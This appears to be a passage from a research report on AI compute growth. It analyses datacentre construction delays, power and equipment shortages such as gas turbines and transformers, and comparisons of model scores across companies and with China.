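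The estimate changed as others repeated it. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Bloomberg used Sightline Climate's data in April for an article about American datacentres, and other outlets then ran more dramatic versions. One was TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. Yet Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported in February that Sightline Climate knew of only nine cancelled projects. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the same numbers from a company called Currence. Sightline Climate had changed its name to Currence in June, as its founders explain in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, so this was not a second estimate.

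Sightline Climate's numbers don't fit together well. Only 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction, and the firm says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. At that speed, almost none of the other 11 GW could open in 2026, so about 69% of the total would be late. The firm must have expected some unusually fast construction or suspected that its records were incomplete.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think the records were very incomplete. They say two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Counts of what opened in 2025 support them. Sightline Climate found nearly 6 GW worldwide, while Goldman Sachs found 8.5 GW and SynMax about 11 GW in the United States alone. Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. But from the start they had left out projects they considered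 unrealistic, so the steady forecast doesn't mean that developers were meeting their announced dates.

Another common claim, that only half of planned capacity will be built, comes from a Goldman Sachs forecast of how much would open on time. In May 2026, its analysts predicted that about 60% of American capacity scheduled for the following year would open on time, and about 50% of capacity scheduled for the following two years. Historically, 72% of datacentres due within a year had opened on time. Some of the missing capacity comes from duplicate applications, because developers often apply in several regions and build only in the best one. The Week's *Data centers* later reported that only 50% of planned capacity "may actually come to fruition in the near term", without mentioning that the forecast was about opening on time.

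| Estimate | Capacity or sites covered | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | large sites worldwide due in 2026 | not running by the end of the year | 30–50% |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | United States, due within one year | not open by the scheduled date | about 40% |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | United States, due within two years | not open by the scheduled date | about 50% |
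| SynMax, 2026 | American sites due in 2026 | more than three months behind | about 40% |

The SynMax figure appeared in the Financial Times, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* notes that the companies denied being late.

Microsoft's lower spending in 2026 is better evidence of delay, because the company was reporting on its own business, but the amount is small. In July, Microsoft cut its forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, mainly because it began to spread long datacentre leases over 25 years instead of 15, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Its plans had not changed. In October, it cut the forecast to $170 billion because of late deliveries, which delayed about 3% of the year's spending by some months. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that other companies were late in supplying GPUs that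 Microsoft had arranged to rent, and that Microsoft expected the capacity in the first half of 2027.

Delays may be worse in 2027. Business Report gives a forecast of 37 GW of datacentre capacity due to open in the United States that year. In early August 2026, developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it, and at the median pace a project that started then would finish in early 2028. SynMax therefore expects only a little over 20 GW to open in 2027. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* suggests that some companies use 2027 as a placeholder, which lets them look ambitious without having to deliver soon.

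Goldman Sachs also became less optimistic about 2027. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* reports that in October the bank raised its forecast of American datacentre capacity at the end of 2026 from 59 GW to 64 GW, and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 from 95 GW to 90 GW. The analysts called the outlook largely unchanged, but the growth they expected during 2027 fell from 36 GW to 26 GW.

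For research, the length of the delays matters as much as their number. Suppose that half of all new capacity always opens six months late, and that total capacity would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 each year, as world capacity recently did. Companies would always have about 19% less compute than planned, but it would still grow at the same rate. Delays would slow growth only if they kept getting longer or led investors to stop funding new projects.

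### Labour, permits and local opposition

The most common causes of delay are shortages of labour and equipment, according to Goldman Sachs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the Abilene site alone needed a few thousand construction workers. Companies there have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. American developers have begun to assemble more of the datacentre in factories, partly because this reduces the number of skilled workers needed on site.

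Delivery speed also depends on the developer's experience. The Week cites an estimate that first-time developers are building almost half of the American datacentre pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that such developers often set timetables that leave no room for bad weather or late suppliers.

Local opposition is growing. In a June 2026 poll by Reuters and Ipsos, only 14% of Americans said they would support an AI datacentre for a technology company in their own community. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums, or temporary bans on new building permits. But Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that these have had little effect on capacity so far. Four counties in Indiana had adopted moratoriums, and none of them had any datacentres. Maine had less than 5 MW of datacentre capacity planned, and its governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

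Opponents can still delay a well-funded project for years if it depends on a contested permit. Project Jupiter is a 2.2 GW campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use for OpenAI, with its own gas-fired power supply. In March 2026 the state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Three days later, after about 7,155 public comments, the state's environment department postponed its decision on the air permits and ordered a hearing. In May federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline's route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the site to have power until 2029, and Epoch AI estimates that construction will finish at the end of 2028. Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract.

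### Chips, memory and packaging

A finished datacentre also needs chips, and making an AI chip takes three scarce things. The first is factory capacity to fabricate the processor, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The second is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed the processor data fast enough. The third is capacity at the packaging plants that join the processor and memory into one unit. A shortage of any of the three limits the number of finished GPUs.

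Prices suggest that memory is now very scarce. TechRadar quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia as saying that datacentres are taking memory supply away from consumer products and that memory costs have risen roughly fivefold since early 2025. That increase is for memory in general, not just high-bandwidth memory, but the same few companies make both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory and can move production between them.

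Chipmakers cannot expand production quickly. Epoch AI reports that machines from ASML, the main supplier of advanced chipmaking equipment, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, including delivery, installation and the time needed to reduce the number of faulty chips. Building a new factory takes four to five years, including permits. Construction alone was expected to take about three years for TSMC's factory in Arizona.

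Better designs partly make up for this. Each of the Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at Abilene provides about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so computing capacity can grow much faster than the number of chips. But each Blackwell also uses about twice as much silicon as an H100, so the factories still have to expand.

Because of these lead times, the world's supply of new GPUs is largely fixed for the next year or two. One company can get GPUs sooner by outbidding others, but if every company spends more, most of the extra money goes to higher prices until new factories open.

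### Record construction and the 2022 prediction

Despite the delays, companies are building more than ever. Additions set a record in 2025, and 2026 was on track to beat it, according to a Sightline Climate analyst quoted by Axios. SynMax's *Placing the bust* counts about 46 GW of American capacity at sites where developers began clearing land between January 2025 and June 2026. That is about as much as the country's entire capacity at the end of 2025, by Goldman Sachs's figures.

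Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record can double in less time than it takes to build a large datacentre because several companies started building at about the same time and took the record in turn.

Cancelled plans don't always reduce total capacity. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW.

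Earlier forecasters also expected the growth of compute to run into limits. OpenAI researchers had found that compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In *AI and Compute*, a CSET report, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that if this continued, a single model would cost more than the Apollo space programme's yearly budget, adjusted for the size of today's economy, by October 2024 and more than America's GDP by June 2026. By the end of 2025, training one model would take every datacentre GPU in the world for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

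As predicted, training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months. That pace is growth of about 11.5 times a year, while Epoch AI gives a more recent rate of five times a year. Training GPT-4.5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the middle of Epoch AI's estimates and 50% utilisation. The old trend would have reached about 400 times that amount by the end of 2024.

Lohn and Musser's predictions have held up less well. They expected progress to depend far more on efficient methods and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and they described traffic between chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. At the time, a large training run used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI later trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000, and xAI then built Colossus with more than 100,000. Even at fivefold growth a year, training compute increases 625-fold in four years.

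## The electricity record: how much power can be supplied, and when

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period. A one-gigawatt datacentre running at full power for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Developers plan in gigawatts because power plants and grid connections must meet peak demand, while national statistics are usually given in terawatt-hours.

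### From one chip to a gigawatt

One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts (kW). If the processors, memory and networking equipment around it add 50%, the total is 1.8 kW per chip. If cooling and electrical losses then add 25% to that total, each chip needs 2.25 kW, and one gigawatt would run about 444,000 chips.

The site in Abilene allows more power per chip. It has 1.2 GW for about 400,000 Blackwells, the equivalent of a million H100s, which works out to 3 kW per Blackwell. Spare capacity for hot days and equipment failures may explain the difference. At 3 kW per chip, one gigawatt runs about 333,000 Blackwells, with the computing power of 833,000 H100s.

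Electricity is a small part of the cost of that compute. ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb* cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie as saying that new gas plants in Texas would need a price of $78 to $100 per megawatt-hour to be worth building. At $100, a gigawatt of electricity costs $876 million a year, while the chips it runs would rent for about $19 billion a year at $2.60 per H100-hour. Even if its price doubled, the electricity would cost less than a tenth of the rent. A delay is much more expensive, because each month without power loses about $1.6 billion of compute.

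### Why local supply runs short first

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's datacentres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Datacentres' share was about 1.5% in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*.

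The IEA's projection has hardly changed since 2025, although technology companies now plan to spend far more. In the agency's slides *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) attributes this to shortages of energy equipment and chips.

In the United States the share is larger. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that datacentres could use nearly 12% of the country's electricity by 2030. According to ERRA's summary, *IEA Report*, the IEA expected in 2025 that datacentres would account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States.

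Some regions can also run short of electricity when the country as a whole has enough. A surplus in one region can't supply a datacentre in another if the power lines between them are full, and Wood Mackenzie estimates that new transmission lines are five to ten years away. Developers tend to build near cities, where other customers already need the power. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI datacentres under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

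PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has one of the worst shortages. It has commitments to supply 78 GW of datacentres but only 36 GW of new generating capacity on the way, according to Wood Mackenzie. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. In its auction for 2028–29, the price reached the maximum allowed, yet PJM secured 6.8 GW less than it needed, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı*. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW. A higher price limit might have attracted more capacity, but not quickly, because developers of gas plants would have had to wait years for turbines.

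### Grid connections and the Texas pause

Most datacentre developers prefer a grid connection to making their own electricity. The grid operator first studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the new site, and then has to finish any upgrades needed. Duplicate applications inflate the queue of waiting projects, so its size is a poor measure of future demand.

The Texas queue is the most extreme example. By August 2026 it held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them datacentres. Their requests totalled more than 474 GW, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of datacentres seeking connections.

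According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first combined study of large new users. It also stopped giving datacentres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to start drawing power. The pause did not cover construction, so the title of Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) was too broad.

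On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to datacentres. This agency regulates air pollution, so the order could delay developers who planned to burn gas on site instead of using the grid. The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, and some news reports wrongly said Texas had lifted its whole freeze. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended its own pause.

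That pause may last for some time. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. But Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

In September, ERCOT provisionally listed the projects that Batch Zero would cover. It placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in the top tier and 158 projects, totalling 127.9 GW, in a second tier for further study. It excluded another 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW. The top tier alone would add demand equal to nearly three quarters of the state's record.

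State regulators have also proposed a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the peak power they reserve. This should discourage developers from reserving power they may never use, but it would hardly deter a serious AI company, because electricity costs little compared with chips.

A developer can sometimes connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when supply is short. The IEA recommends these flexible connections, and in June federal regulators ordered grid operators to study ways to connect large users faster. Wood Mackenzie warns that grid operators see flexible connections as a temporary measure until they can build new lines.

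### The shortage of gas turbines

Many developers and utilities have turned to gas, but factories can't make enough turbines for gas-fired power plants. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* puts global orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025. Other counts give 100 to 103 GW for orders placed during the year. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* (November 2026) includes forecasts by the investment bank Jefferies, and cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI* gives the bank's forecast for 2030.

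| Gas turbines worldwide | GW a year |
|---|---|
| Current production capacity | 60–70 |
| Orders in 2025 | 100–110 |
| Production capacity in 2028, forecast | 87 |
| Demand in 2028, forecast | 129 |
| Production capacity in 2030, forecast | 111 |

American buyers now wait an average of six years for a gas turbine, according to Wood Mackenzie. Mitsubishi Power, one of the three main manufacturers, quotes a delivery time of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The same article cites a February forecast by Wood Mackenzie that waits would start to fall by 2027 as factories expand.

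The manufacturers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova is increasing production from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028. The hardest parts to make are the blades in the hottest section, which only a few suppliers can produce in large numbers. Manufacturers also worry that demand could collapse. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) reports that their shares fell in January 2025 when DeepSeek released a model that reportedly needed 40% less energy per task.

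Published prices for gas turbines are hard to compare. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. Reuters cites an Aurora Energy Research figure of $2,000 to $2,500. A researcher at the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in Utility Dive that average prices had risen from $2,000 to $3,000 in six months. The higher figures probably include much more than the turbine, because a complete gas plant cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, according to Dünya. Wood Mackenzie estimates that turbines make up only 20–30% of the cost of an efficient plant.

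### Generating power on site

Some developers are building small power plants beside their datacentres. American developers have proposed or begun developing 47 GW of on-site gas power, according to Kauf. Only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of datacentres worldwide by 2030.

A datacentre without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30–70% more capacity than the datacentre uses. A one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, costing $3.3 to $4.3 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt. The chips and buildings would cost about $29 billion, at the earlier estimate of $35,000 per H100-equivalent. On-site power therefore adds 11–15% to the investment. The extra cost is worth paying if the site opens even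 three months sooner as a result.

Developers who can't wait for large turbines buy whatever is available. In April 2026, Crusoe, which builds AI datacentres, ordered 13 turbines derived from jet engines, with a total capacity of 650 MW. The Finnish company Wärtsilä has sold American datacentres about 3 GW of gas engines since spring 2025. Some developers install more than 100 small turbines of different makes at one site.

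The market for used turbines is also busy. Well-maintained ones sell for $1.5 to $1.7 million per megawatt, and refurbished ones for about $1.3 million. Two small turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, while new ones would have cost $35 million and taken five years to arrive. But used turbines may have little life left and incomplete maintenance records, and an analyst told Reuters that there are too few of them to make up for much of the delay.

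AI also puts unusual strain on generators. The IEA reports that the power drawn by AI servers can repeatedly rise or fall by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Wood Mackenzie says that such swings can damage engines and turbines, and that only the richest and most experienced companies can manage on-site power.

### Project Jupiter's pipeline

On-site generation also needs fuel, and Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, is still waiting for its gas pipeline. The campus avoids the turbine shortage by using fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026) gives their total capacity as 2.46 GW.

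In July 2026 the state land commissioner refused for the second time to let the pipeline cross state land. She cited environmental concerns and the small amount of money the state would receive (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). In August the pipeline company told federal regulators that it expected a delay to 2027.

The fuel cells also need an air-quality permit. New Mexico's Supreme Court suspended the permit hearing in August, then let the process resume on 17 September. By then the official in charge had withdrawn, and the state had not appointed a replacement or set a new date (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). The state had to decide by 23 November, and the developer had warned the court that a long suspension could make that deadline impossible to meet (KANW, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies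 Project Jupiter request*).

In October the state's attorney general told federal regulators that their environmental review of the pipeline was inadequate because it left out emissions from the campus the pipeline would serve, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026).

Early plans put the cost of the pipeline at $60 million. By the figures above, a 2.2 GW campus could hold about $64 billion of chips and buildings. Its backers could easily pay ten times as much for the pipeline, but they would still need permission to build it.

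### Transformers

Every large datacentre and power plant also needs transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for transmission over long distances and lower it again for use. The biggest ones are usually custom-made. Trapnell describes a Johns Hopkins University study that found waits for transformers had grown from about six months in 2022 to more than two years.

Wood Mackenzie's figures for waiting times vary by type of equipment. In its *Mind the gap*, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and disconnects circuits. Balaraman's Reuters article, *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*, reports that the wait for transformers that connect power plants to the grid exceeded 160 weeks in early 2026. The wait for high-voltage circuit breakers rose from 77 weeks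 in 2023 to 125 weeks in late 2025.

Estimates of the shortage vary. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, in *Transformer troubles*, estimate that American supply of power transformers falls 30% short of demand. The Johns Hopkins researchers predict a shortfall of nearly 15% in 2030 if electricity demand grows quickly, and up to 30% for some other grid equipment. They attribute as much as two thirds of the expected shortages to datacentres.

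Imports provide about 80% of America's power transformers, and tariffs may make them more expensive. Manufacturers have announced $1.8 billion of new factory capacity for the North American market since 2023. Thomas and colleagues say this is not enough, and that a lack of skilled workers and doubts about future demand discourage further investment.

Datacentre developers are better placed than most buyers to get the available transformers. Power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, which matters far more to a small utility than to the owner of $29 billion of chips. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that utilities must outbid developers who can pay extra for speed, and that this will raise household bills.

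### Batteries, solar and nuclear power

Batteries can make better use of the existing electricity supply, although they produce no energy. They smooth rapid swings in demand and can run a datacentre for a while when the grid is short of power. The IEA expects datacentres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. A company can also pause some training runs during a shortage, but customers would notice if a chatbot were interrupted.

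Solar power avoids the wait for turbines, and technology companies signed 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to Development Docket's *IEA* (2026). But datacentres run day and night. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, 1 GW of steady demand needs at least 4 GW of panels and a lot of storage. A smaller solar farm can still reduce how much gas or grid power a site uses. pv magazine describes solar with batteries as a possible but complicated replacement for turbines.

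Restarting closed reactors is the quickest way to add nuclear power. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* lists three American plants due to receive a total of $4.4 billion in federal grants to restart, with Microsoft and Google first in line for the electricity. New small reactors will take much longer. Amazon wants 960 MW from 12 of them, but they may not run until the mid-2030s. TechRadar expects them to cost more than $1 billion, but the actual cost will probably be far higher, since even a gas plant of that size would cost about $2 billion.

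Datacentre operators' conditional agreements with small-reactor projects grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year, according to Development Docket. Few of these reactors could supply power before 2030, and operators can withdraw if the conditions are not met.

### Whether power will stop growth by 2030

The pessimistic view is that a lack of electricity will soon halt datacentre expansion. TechRadar cites a Gartner report which found that growing power demand could stop the construction of new datacentres by 2030. It also cites the insurance broker Howden, which found that datacentres' power demand had grown 19% a year since 2000, while the grid had grown 2% a year. Howden estimates that datacentres would need to get up to 58% of their power from other sources to keep expanding without taking more from the grid.

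The "10x" in TechRadar's title is probably a ratio of growth rates, 19 divided by 2, so it doesn't mean that datacentres need ten times the available power. If both rates continued, datacentres' share of the American grid would rise from 5% in 2025 to about 11% in 2030, close to Lawrence Berkeley's projection. This would cause serious local shortages, but it wouldn't force construction to stop.

Epoch AI and others argue instead that companies able to pay high prices will find the power. Electricity and generators both cost little compared with chips, which supports this view. Datacentres could also outbid other buyers for turbines. Jefferies estimates that American datacentres account for nearly 17 GW of turbine demand in 2026 and could need more than three times as much by 2028. If they took 51 GW of the 87 GW that manufacturers can produce in 2028, all other buyers worldwide would have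 to share 36 GW instead of the 78 GW they want.

If the pessimists are right, new capacity will fall sharply towards 2030 and finished chips will sit in storage with nowhere to run them. If Epoch AI is right, operators will keep opening datacentres but will pay more for electricity, generate more of it themselves and take equipment from other users. Wood Mackenzie's forecast fits Epoch AI's view better. Balaraman reports that the firm expects American datacentre capacity to grow from about 24 GW to 110 GW by 2030.

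Political opposition is the greatest threat to the optimistic view. High bids for turbines and transformers raise other people's electricity bills, and the Texas pause and Project Jupiter's delays followed strong local opposition. A company can build in another state or country instead, but it may lose a year or more.

Growth in compute looks more likely to slow than to stop. The IEA expects the electricity used by AI-focused datacentres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also did 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year, compute would grow 16-fold over those five years, compared with 119-fold at the recent rate of 2.6 times a year. Even if electricity use kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, compute would grow only 41-fold.

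Local power shortages should affect final training runs more than experiments. At 3 kW per chip, an experiment on 1,000 Blackwells needs about 3 MW, which a company can find at many existing sites. A final run on 100,000 needs 300 MW, either at one site or at several linked by very fast connections.

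## Comparisons between companies and years: whether more compute went with faster progress

If more compute speeds up AI research, models should have improved faster when compute grew faster, and the companies with the most compute should have pulled ahead. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the latest year. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in almost a straight line. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a gain of 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

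### Straight lines and exponential curves

A constant yearly rise in index scores while compute multiplies doesn't necessarily mean diminishing returns, because the index has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and going from 150 to 160 may be a much bigger practical improvement than going from 130 to 140.

Whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. A gain of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold growth. If a model with 150 points could complete one-hour tasks, models with 160 and 170 points could complete four-hour and 16-hour tasks. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time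 horizons when it studies them alongside the index, which turns their exponential growth into a straight line.

Neither scale is more correct than the other, but time horizons have become hard to use for the newest models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 points. If a tenfold rise in training compute does the same, fivefold growth a year accounts for 10.5 points of the yearly gain, leaving 3.5 for better methods. But this calculation fails for earlier models, which gained only 6 points a year while training compute was also growing quickly. The later speed-up coincided with a new method, reasoning training. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than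 our annual report can track*, wrote in October 2025 that the recent gains in mathematics and science had come largely without larger training runs.

GPT-5 is the clearest example, scoring 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5 although it probably used less training compute. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 five months earlier. Most of the gain had already appeared in April 2025 with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 147. Reasoning models use more inference compute for each answer, so OpenAI had partly shifted compute from training to inference.

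This comparison is good evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger final training runs, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need more compute for experiments. OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute on work other than final runs, and nobody has shown that it could have developed reasoning training with fewer GPUs.

### Compute-rich companies with weaker models

The table shows each company's highest score in Epoch AI's data, which runs to mid-August 2026. The last column compares each model's release date with the date when the 14-point trend reached the same score.

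| Company | Model and release date in 2026 | Score | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | about level |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | 1 month ahead |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | 5 months behind |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 157.1 | 6 months behind |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 156.4 | 6 months behind |
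| xAI | Grok 4.6, August | 156.2 | 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 8 months behind |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 155.2 | 8 months behind |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, equivalent to about two months, so the order of the last six companies means little. Google's position is also misleading because its entry is one of its smaller, cheaper models. By November, its larger Gemini 4 Carbon had led a different index until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

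The results of xAI and Meta are hard to reconcile with a simple link between more GPUs and faster progress. Meta is one of the biggest spenders on datacentres, and xAI has built some of the world's largest clusters. Yet their models score about the same as those of Chinese companies with far less compute.

Meta and xAI were both once closer to the lead. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129, one point below the record. Nine months later, its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, almost 12 points below the record. xAI's Grok 4 was less than two months behind the trend in July 2025. Over the following year, xAI greatly expanded its computing capacity, but Grok 4.5 scored only 7 points more than Grok 4, while the record rose twice as fast.

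Among the leading companies, Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI, but its best model scored about as well. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, while Anthropic spent about $9 billion in the first half of the year. But OpenAI may have used more of its chips to serve customers, so the gap in research compute could be smaller than the gap in total compute.

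None of these comparisons controls for the quality of staff or management. If xAI had lost good researchers while buying GPUs, for example, its results could have got worse even though the GPUs were helping. But the comparisons do show that the effect of extra compute isn't large enough to outweigh everything else.

### Who uses Colossus

The number of GPUs a company has built can also differ from the number its researchers use. The best example is xAI's original Colossus datacentre, which Anthropic agreed to rent in the spring of 2026. Anthropic took over the whole site, with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the contract runs to May 2029.

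Estimates that still count these GPUs as xAI's will overstate xAI's research compute. It would also be wrong to count them all as Anthropic's research compute. The Tech Capital (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity directly for Claude's paying subscribers, though this may have freed other chips for its researchers.

Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, as saying he was comfortable leasing the site because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. A company whose research was badly short of GPUs would probably have kept both sites. xAI may not have had enough good experiments to fill them, or it may have valued the rent of up to $15 billion a year more than faster research.

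### DeepSeek and the American export controls

The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Josephson compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and scored 4 points more on Epoch AI's index. At the rate of progress at the time, five months would have added only two or three points, so DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than its release date would predict, while using a small fraction of the GPU-hours.

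The difference came mainly from methods, including a mixture-of-experts design. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent, so DeepSeek still needed a lot of compute, though less than Meta. The GPU-hours also exclude experiments, failed runs and anything DeepSeek learned from other companies' published work.

DeepSeek has since fallen further behind. Its R1 reasoning model was about two months behind the trend in January 2025, and V4 Pro was about nine months behind when it came out in April 2026. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

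The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so comparing the two countries provides a rough natural experiment. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that its models are about seven months ahead. A shortage of chips is one plausible reason for this gap. The article also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans rather than money.

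A seven-month lead is small for a tenfold advantage in compute. If compute grows 2.6 times a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had 29 months earlier. If only compute mattered, its models would also be about 29 months behind.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese companies can read published research, study competitors' products and train on the outputs of stronger models, all of which reduce the number of experiments they need to run. They also have many excellent researchers. If they smuggle chips or rent them abroad, the true difference in compute is less than tenfold. The American lead may also be longer than it looks in a comparison of released models, because American companies keep some of their best models for internal use.

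This experiment also shows less about the leading company, because that company has nobody to copy. With a tenth of its GPUs, it might slow down by much more than the seven-month lag suggests.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern. One way to measure their lag is to count the time since another company first released a model with a higher score:

| Open-weight model | Score | First model with a higher score | Lag |
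|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Chinese companies made all three models, so these lags are not independent evidence about compute. The lags also vary too much to show a trend. But a lead of a few months is a small return for a company that spent many times as much as its followers, unless those months are exceptionally valuable.

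### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

Comparing finished models is a poor way to tell how fast research is moving inside a company, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research that AI leads from start to finish under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*.

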